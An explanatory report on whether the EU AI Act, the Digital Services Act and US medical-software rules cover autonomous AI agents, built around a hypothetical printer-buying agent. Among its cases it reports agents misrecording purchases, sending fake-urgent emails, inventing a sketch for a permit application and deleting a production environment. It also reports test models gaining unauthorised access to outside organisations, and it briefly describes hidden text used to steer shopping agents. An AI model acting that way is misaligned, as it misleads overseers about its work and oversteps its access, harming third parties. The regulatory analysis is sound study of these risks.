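# Whether AI rules written for recommender systems and chatbots cover autonomous agents

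## What the rules assumed and what an agent does differently

Legislatures, regulators and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) all write rules for it, as do the employers, schools and public bodies that use it. Most of the rules now in force date from a time when AI systems ranked things, made predictions or answered questions, and a person looked at the result before anything happened. The European Union's AI Act is typical. Lawmakers began work on it in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before AI agents came into wide use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Agents buy things, send messages, log in to accounts, delete files and negotiate, often without anyone checking each step.

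Whether the older rules cover agents involves two questions that often have different answers. The first is whether a rule's wording applies to an agent or to the people behind it. The second is whether complying with the rule still achieves what its drafters wanted.

### Recommender systems, chatbots and agents

A recommender system selects or orders items for someone to look at, such as films, posts or products. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, defines the term more narrowly. Prighter's *General Provisions* reproduces the definition, which covers systems that an online platform uses to suggest information to people in its own interface, or to set the order and prominence of what they see there. A chatbot answers in conversation, for example by giving advice, summarising a contract or drafting a letter. Both produce outputs, meaning anything a system passes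 to a person or another program, such as a ranking, a prediction or a text.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with tools, with limited human involvement. The tools are other pieces of software, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. An action is a step that changes something outside the system: a purchase, a sent message, a deleted file. The same words can fall on either side of the line. A complaint letter on the screen is an output, but if the system sends it, the sending is an action, and a stranger now has a letter to answer. (The EU AI Act draws the line elsewhere and counts decisions among a system's outputs.)

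*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines an agent as a service that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. By that test, searching the web does not turn a chatbot into an agent. The DRCF brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its paper also counts agents that run on recommender systems instead of language models, so a recommender may well be part of an agent.

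Suppose a small company gives an office agent a mailbox and a payment card. The office manager types a single instruction to replace the broken printer for under 300 euros and get the old one refunded. The agent reads the rankings in an online shop, logs in with the company's stored password, writes to a support employee about the old printer, buys a new one and negotiates over the refund.

The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The support employee is a third party, someone the agent deals with or affects but who never instructed it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the firm that develops the agent, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The company is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority and for professional purposes.

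With older tools, the manager takes part in every step of the same errand. The shop's recommender lists some printers, and the manager picks one. A chatbot drafts the complaint, and the manager softens a sentence and sends it. Then the manager types in the card number.

### Six premises

Drafters of the older rules could take that pair of hands for granted. No statute sets out their assumptions as a list, but six of them are easy enough to reconstruct:

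1. The system produces an output.
2. A person reads the output.
3. That person decides what to do about it.
4. That person is the user of the system.
5. Any harm passes through that person's choice.
6. There is time to stop before the harm occurs.

The central assumption, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, is that the impact of AI is "necessarily mediated by human users". The stated purposes of particular rules reflect it. The AI Act requires that people who interact with an AI system learn that it is one, which helps them "take informed decisions", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). That purpose depends on someone reading the notice while they still have a decision to make. The explanatory text of the Digital Services Act, in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent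 and safe online environment*, asks online services to make clear when a customer is writing to a chatbot and to offer a channel that does not rely on automation alone. The notice is useful because the customer can switch to that channel. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that classical legal remedies such as monitoring and sanctions assume "human-paced decision-making".

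The premises never held for every automated system. The Digital Services Act itself covers content moderation "whether automated or not", which includes actions such as removing posts and suspending accounts. But a platform moderating content acts on its own users within its own service, while an agent acts in other people's shops, inboxes and accounts.

### What each new ability removes

Rules written for recommender systems and chatbots assume that the system only produces an output, but an agent with tools can also act on that output. It can rank printers and buy one without anyone reading the ranking, so harm can occur without a person choosing the purchase. If the shop has pushed an overpriced model to the top of its list, the agent may buy it, and the office manager may find out only when the printer arrives.

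When an agent can use stored passwords, login tokens or card details by itself, the user that a service registers may not be a person. A shop's computers, for example, record a visit from a company's account although no employee is at the keyboard. The people affected by an agent's actions may also not be using AI at all. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which tests agents by letting them run businesses, opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona sent suppliers emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, through an online service that did not ask for Sweden's electronic ID, and attached a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison objects that these experiments take up the time of people who never opted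 in, and wants a human to check outbound actions that affect others.

During a long task, an agent makes decisions without consulting the user. The office manager gave a one-sentence instruction at the start, and the agent then decides whether a refurbished printer counts as a replacement or a voucher counts as a refund. The manager may never learn that these questions came up. Speed makes oversight even harder. The DRCF warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays at nearly the same moment. Even an errand that runs for days can leave almost no time to stop the payment.

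When agents deal with each other, there may be no person reading on either side. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no employee approved any of them beforehand. Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy agents this way. In parallel, simulated rounds, some employees were given a weaker model without knowing it. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through the stronger agent and $38 through the weaker one, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The result calls for caution because the participants were volunteers judging trades that were never carried out. Still, it suggests a problem for any rule that relies on complaints, since a person who neither made the bad choice nor notices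 it will not know to complain. Harm can also arise from interactions between agents that each behave acceptably. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo that grew out of a 2026 workshop, describes such system-level risks as beyond what current governance frameworks can handle.

### A matter of degree

The premises do not all fail together. The DRCF grades AI services on five levels of autonomy, which the printer errand can illustrate:

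| Level | What the system does | The printer errand |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does what someone asks in the moment, without memory or external actions | Summarises reviews that the manager pastes in |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes next moves, but leaves execution to the person | Finds three printers and drafts the refund letter |
| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once someone authorises it, then reports back | Buys the printer, claims the refund, reports |
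| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Detects that the printer is failing, arranges a replacement, asks before paying |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs the equipment budget and decides whether the office needs a printer |

All six premises hold for a tool. They mostly hold for an assistant, because the person still makes the purchase. They fail for an operator while the workflow is running. Gardhouse and colleagues write that agents break the assumption of a human go-between "by definition", which is slightly too strong, because an agent that must ask before it pays keeps a person in that step. The same product can also move up a level when an administrator changes a setting.

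In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the two levels above them largely theoretical. That description was soon out of date. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona opened the next month, and Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona had placed job advertisements, secured permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, on a budget of $21,000. But the scale measures how much people let a system do, not how well the system does it. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. According to Andon Labs, Mona lost all record of earlier orders once they fell outside the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The café still had no profit in November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti,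 2026), and on most days it logged fewer than ten purchases.

### How errors build up over many steps

An earlier, smaller business shows the mechanism in more detail. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search, email, a notebook, a chat channel to its customers and control over prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, reports that the shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned why it gave staff a 25% discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes,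 but it was offering them again within days.

The loss came from the sequence of these steps. Apart from the imaginary account, few of them would have alarmed a reviewer who looked at them one at a time, the way one reviews a chatbot's answers. A discount for a colleague, for example, is ordinary.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), went better. Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still could not pay for stock itself, so a human checked each purchase, and staff could still mislead it. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when Anthropic handed the system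 to Wall Street Journal reporters, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Those models are all old now. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he did not think humans could do much better at running the vending machine, though he is not a neutral judge. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports his remark, also describes a newer purchasing agent that faced dozens of requests at once from the staff of Fortune magazine. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Anyone supervising the agent by reading its notes would have been misled about what it had bought.

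### Rules that apply and rules that work

A rule applies to an agent if its wording covers the agent or the people behind it, and the rule works if complying with it achieves its purpose.

In Anthropic's shop, a rule applied to an agent but did not work. In the second phase, another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve every financial decision. The rule clearly covered Claudius, the shopkeeper, which did submit its requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the revenue altogether. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so Anthropic did not get the independent judgement it had wanted.

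A rule can also suit an agent but not apply to it. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, so that people can judge what they are looking at. If the office agent sent the manager a shortlist of three printers before buying one, the same explanation would be just as useful to the manager. But the shortlist comes from software that the company runs for itself, and the Act's definition of a recommender system covers only systems that an online platform uses in its own interface.

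Official statements about agents tend to settle first whether the wording of existing rules covers them. The four regulators in the DRCF agree that agents fall within existing UK regimes, but that leaves open how well the duties in those regimes will work. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in the EU AI Act. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its human oversight provisions suit them badly because people build agents to run largely without humans.

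## Whether an agent falls within the EU AI Act, and in which risk class

The AI Act has no legal category called "agent". It regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines by what they do rather than how developers build them, and it has separate rules for the large models inside many of those systems.

### The definition, element by element

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that an AI agent satisfies every part of the definition. The office agent that replaces the broken printer shows why:

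- "Machine-based system": the agent is software.
- "Varying levels of autonomy": this covers an agent that asks before every payment as well as one that never asks.
- "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment": the agent might note that a supplier delivered late and avoid that supplier next time. Because of the word "may", an agent that never learns anything also qualifies.
- "Explicit or implicit objectives": the manager states the price limit and leaves unsaid that the new printer should work.
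- "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs": the agent works out its next step from shop pages and emails, without a script.
- "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions": the refund letter is content and the choice of printer is a decision. The list doesn't mention purchases or deletions, but the words "such as" leave it open, and a decision precedes each of those actions anyway.
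- "Can influence physical or virtual environments": the order changes the shop's records and puts a printer in the office.

The definition covers agents and recommender systems on the same terms, because a ranking also influences its environment once somebody acts on it. Nannini and colleagues think the last element of the definition, influence on an environment, captures exactly what separates agents from models that merely produce text, but that seems to overstate how well it distinguishes them. The definition attaches no extra duty to the ability to act.

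The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reaches the same conclusion. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into other products. An agent typically contains such a model, so a single product can fall under both sets of rules. The developer of the model is then responsible for the model, and the firm that sells the agent is responsible for the system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

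### Why being covered settles little

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, and the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as relevant to agents. The Act also requires some systems to disclose that they are AI. Most of its other duties for AI systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems.

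A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside assessor to check, as it does for many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

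The risk class therefore depends on the field of use and the provider's own description of the system, and hardly at all on how much the system can do by itself. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot remove the system from the Annex III list. A tool that suggests a ranking to a recruiter is in the same class as an agent that rejects applicants by itself. The printer agent is not high-risk, even though it has a payment card, because Annex III does not cover buying office supplies.

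Causing serious damage does not by itself make an agent high-risk under the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, recount that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, triggering a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Yet Nannini and colleagues' table of agent types lists only transparency duties and cybersecurity law for coding agents, with no high-risk entry.

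### Three agents and forty job applications

Suppose the small company advertises a support job and receives forty applications. Who carries which duties depends on the agent that handles them and on what its vendor has written about it:

| Agent | High-risk? | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for screening applicants | Yes | Vendor | Company |
| General office agent that the company tells to screen, where the vendor has not consistently excluded recruitment | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading | Vendor | Company |
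| General office agent that the company tells to screen, where the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment | Yes, if the company's use changes the purpose | Company | Company |
| General office agent that starts screening unasked, where the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment | Probably not | Vendor, of an ordinary system | Company |

An agent sold for screening job applicants is easy to classify as high-risk, because Annex III lists systems for recruitment and selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a system qualifies if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not make the final choice. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as converting file formats, but ranking applicants goes well beyond that.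 Splitting the work among separate agents that extract the data, score it and write the emails does not avoid this classification, because the draft treats agents that serve a high-risk purpose through linked actions as a single system.

The general office agent is harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing a different purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could cover chatbots and agentic systems. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice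 can interpret the Act with authority. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

If the vendor has excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, the company might still use the agent for it. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. The company would then need a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the original vendor owes a new provider: technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk owes none of this,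 so a small company could have to meet a provider's obligations without the vendor's documentation.

It is unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) treats a company as a provider if it builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system, with a prepared prompt that takes in a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. It is less certain whether staff become providers when they rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare work experience. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Agents make the line harder to draw, because a manager can type "rank these forty people and turn down the weakest thirty" and get the same work done without anyone building a recruiting tool.

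In the remaining case, the manager only asks the agent to clear the company's inbox. The agent finds the job applications, ranks them and sends out rejections, although neither the vendor nor the company intended it to recruit anyone. Under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The passage on linked actions also requires an intended high-risk purpose. Schnurr, who examines nearly the same situation, finds Article 25 "not well-suited" to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The thirty rejected applicants are no better off than if a screening agent had turned them down, but nobody had a high-risk duty to test this agent for bias. If the manager discovers the rejections and lets the agent carry on, the argument that the company has changed the agent's purpose becomes stronger, but Article 25 does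 not specify whether tolerating a use counts as changing the purpose.

The Commission's strict reading would close much of this gap. A vendor that advertises an agent for any task would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, so the agent's later drift into high-risk uses would make no legal difference. But this reading also favours a vendor that carefully excludes those uses in writing, even if nothing in the software stops the agent from opening a CV. Nannini and colleagues advise vendors to restrict the agent's purpose technically as well as in the contract, or to build for the strictest risk class they can foresee.

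Businesses that give an agent a broad job will soon face this problem. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, placed job advertisements as one of its many tasks. Under the draft reading, Annex III does not cover an advertisement that every visitor to a website can see, but it does cover ranking the people who respond.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

The vendor of the screening agent may not remain its provider, because whoever substantially modifies the system becomes the provider. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

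Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu is one, since that may change the risk without changing any code. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, whether that is a substantial modification depends on what the assessment anticipated.

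For agents, the important changes may not involve the model. Schnurr's list of changes that can affect compliance includes new external tools, revised system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and different arrangements for human oversight. Suppose the screening agent originally only proposes rejections, but the company then connects it to a mailbox and switches off the approval step. If the vendor's assessment covered that configuration, the company remains a deployer. If it did not, the company may have become the provider through these two changes. Vendors can therefore influence who later bears the provider's obligations by writing the original assessment broadly or narrowly.

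The test also compares an agent's later behaviour with an earlier conformity assessment, which a general office agent outside the high-risk class has never had. The Commission plans to issue separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

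The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and lawmakers have postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026. The duties for systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment agents, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products and their safety components start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

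Some older agents may stay outside the Act for longer. The draft guidelines describe a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market by a cut-off date, which they give as 2 August 2026. Outside the public sector, such a system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors update agents often, so whether older agents stay exempt will depend largely on how strictly authorities read "significant".

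The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What model providers must do about autonomy and tool use

Autonomy and tool use barely affect an AI system's risk class, but they can affect how a model is classified. The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is the risk that the most advanced capabilities could affect the EU market, public safety or society on a large scale. A model can fall into this group because of the amount of computation used to train it or because the Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is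 designated.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how providers can meet these duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise it, providers must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, taking into account how a model adapts during use and whether it might collude with other AI systems. They have to test the model together with the tools and surrounding software that turn it into an agent, and see how it behaves over a sequence of actions, not just how it answers isolated questions. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

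These parts of the Act's framework come closest to regulating agents as agents, but they apply to the model's developer and only to very large-scale risks. Wrongly rejecting an applicant, for example, does not count as a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model provider cannot fully anticipate dangers that arise only once someone else connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace.

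A firm that connects a model to a browser and a payment card will rarely become a model provider. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. Connecting a model to tools takes no training, although it may change what the model can do far more than fine-tuning would.

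### Whether the gap lies in the law or in the agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that an AI system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that different people hold clearly separate roles. These assumptions easily fail for agents. The example of the forty applications supports this, since a single instruction may turn the company from deployer into provider, and the inbox agent starts doing recruitment work after deployment without anyone having changed it.

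They also object to the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, because accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. An agent that distributes scarce housing assistance, for example, has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing framework and see no need for a new category, because the Act's definition is functional. In their view, a provider's duties depend on the field the agent works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. They therefore recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

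But they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use, for instance as it accumulates memories. The Act allows such changes in a high-risk system if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. A provider that cannot trace how the behaviour has changed cannot show that the changes stayed within those bounds.

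Both papers accept that the Act covers agents, but they differ on what it means when an agent cannot comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats this as the law working as intended, since product safety rules exist to keep products off the market until someone shows they are safe. This argument is persuasive for the agent sold for screening, because its vendor will have to show compliance before selling it, but it does not help with the inbox agent, for which nobody has to show anything. An exhaustive inventory is also hard to imagine for an agent with a web browser, which can take any action that a website allows. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on general-purpose agents. Neither view has been tested in a real dispute under the high-risk rules, and no such dispute can arise before December 2027.

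### Models that left their tests

Real incidents have already raised a different problem with the scope of the rules for models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model is on the market or in service, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions".

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reached the real computer systems of outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, and that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that in the summer an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised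 access to three organisations.

Whether the exclusion covers these tests depends on what "real-world conditions" means. According to Schnurr, the Act defines testing in such conditions as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. A planned trial with volunteers fits that definition. A closed test from which a model escapes does not fit it well, because the company never meant to run a trial outside. Read literally, the Act would therefore apply to the planned trial but exempt the closed test, even though the model escaped. The phrase could instead be read to include any test in which the model interacts with real systems. That reading suits the Act's likely aim of protecting people outside the laboratory, but it does not fit the definition easily.

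The Commission instead told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about the May incident, so it evidently thinks that at least the reporting duty can apply to a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori pointed out that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market".

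Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that never go on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, which the paper cites, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. A passage in the Act's preamble supports Andrš's view. Schnurr explains that it exempts companies from the Act's model duties for their own models that they use purely internally, unless those models pose systemic risk. This is a good argument for covering an advanced model that a developer's own staff use every day, but a weaker one for covering a model that the developer has so far only tested.

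The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents after the Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

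Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedies come from product law. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which has little effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

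## Recommending and choosing: rules on ranking and advice

The AI Act's definition of an AI system treats recommendations and decisions alike, but older rules on ranking and advice depend on the difference. A recommendation leaves the choice to a person. When a shop puts a printer at the top of a list, somebody still decides whether to buy it. Rules on recommendations protect that choice, for example by requiring the shop to explain the order of its list or by ensuring that an expert can check advice before following it.

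### Explaining a ranking

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The text, which Prighter reproduces, requires them to use "plain and intelligible language", state the criteria that matter most in determining what the platform suggests, and give reasons for the relative importance of the parameters. Platforms must also describe any options for changing the parameters, but the article does not require them to offer any. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them directly from the ranking. Very large platforms must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user.

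The law firm Freshfields notes that Article 27 does not cover search engines and does not require platforms to disclose every parameter. It also does not cover a shop that sells only its own stock, because the Act limits the term "online platform" to services that publish what other people supply. The example therefore has the office agent look for its printer on a marketplace with many sellers.

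The duty applies even if no human ever opens the marketplace's website. It protects the "recipients of the service", who include companies, and the small company is a recipient because it uses the marketplace through its agent. The marketplace complies by publishing the explanation, whoever reads it.

It is less clear whether the duty still works. Hardly anyone reads terms and conditions before buying a printer. An agent could read them in seconds, sort the list by price, or ignore the order and compare every listing. Article 27 may therefore be more useful to a buyer with such an agent than to a person shopping alone. However, the developer has to design the agent to read the explanation, which describes the ranking only in general, not why a particular printer is at the top that day. The Act separately requires platforms to label advertisements, but a label helps only if the agent treats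 it as a reason for caution. The manager, whose judgement the explanation was meant to inform, sees neither the explanation nor the label.

### Manipulating a reader that is software

Article 25 bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article mentions giving one option more prominence, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

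All of these work on human attention or patience. A pop-up that wears a person down may have no effect on an agent, while an agent may follow text that no person would notice, such as white letters on a white background. If a marketplace hid such text in its pages to steer agents towards an expensive printer, Article 25 would probably forbid it. Only people and organisations are users in the legal sense, so the agent is not one, but the company is, and the marketplace has interfered with the software through which the company decides. But nobody at the company decided anything about this printer, so the marketplace could argue that it had impaired no one's ability to make a free and informed decision.

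The article also binds only platforms, so a seller who hides instructions to agents in its own product description does not breach it. It does not apply where EU law on unfair commercial practices already covers the conduct. That law protects consumers, so it would often apply instead if a private person's shopping agent were misled, but not when the office agent buys for a business.

### Whether a buying agent is itself a recommender system

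The office agent falls outside the Act's definition of a recommender system because the company runs it for itself. An agent that belongs to the marketplace is more likely to meet the definition. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026. It uses a customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and purchases. When such an agent shows products in the marketplace's own app, it easily fits the definition, because a platform is using it to suggest information to its users.

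The definition fits less well if the agent buys something without showing it to the user first. It covers suggesting information to users and determining its order or prominence, but here the user sees only a receipt, which neither suggests nor ranks anything. The agent may have ranked fifty printers internally, but a ranking that nobody sees is hard to call a suggestion. On a literal reading, the duty to explain under Article 27 therefore shrinks as the agent takes over more of the choice, which is the opposite of what the article should do.

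Article 27 applies to the system rather than to each ranking, so an agent that sometimes shows products would need a published explanation of its main parameters even if it makes other purchases without showing any. A marketplace agent that only bought products and never displayed them would still fall outside the rule.

### Medical advice that a professional can check

US law on medical software takes the human choice more seriously. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a piece of software must meet four criteria:

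1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

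*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, contains the FDA's current reading. A recommendation may inform a professional's judgement but not "replace or direct" it. Software that offers a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion. Software that gives a single specific directive does not, although the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria. For example, the software might name one approved antibiotic for the doctor to consider.

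Professionals need information and time to review a recommendation independently. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. For critical, urgent decisions, the agency does not accept that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 version dropped most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third criterion, but added urgency and the level of automation to the discussion of independent review.

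As written, the exemption handles agents better than Article 27 does. A marketplace can meet its duty to explain even if no person reads the explanation. But a medical software company that removes the professional loses the exemption, and its product falls back under the device rules if it otherwise meets the definition of a device. This can happen even if lawmakers did not foresee agents, provided a regulator is willing to apply the law.

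### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic agreed to test AI for renewing prescriptions. The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), runs for 12 months under a state programme that can suspend Utah's own rules for companies testing AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a chatbot asks patients about their medicines and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. It passes difficult cases to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, but may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The law firm Dinsmore reports that a renewal costs the patient $4.

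The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of oversight for software that handles prescription renewals. In Phase One, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In Phase Three, clinicians check a random sample. The software could ask the same questions and reach the same conclusions in every phase, but it only recommends in Phase One and acts from Phase Two on, because a doctor no longer has to approve the renewal first.

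The later phases cannot fit the federal exemption because no professional receives a recommendation before it takes effect. A doctor who reviews the basis for a recommendation afterwards may find that the patient has already collected the drug. Even Phase One is a doubtful fit, because the chatbot deals directly with patients and the FDA treats software that supports or gives recommendations to patients as a device.

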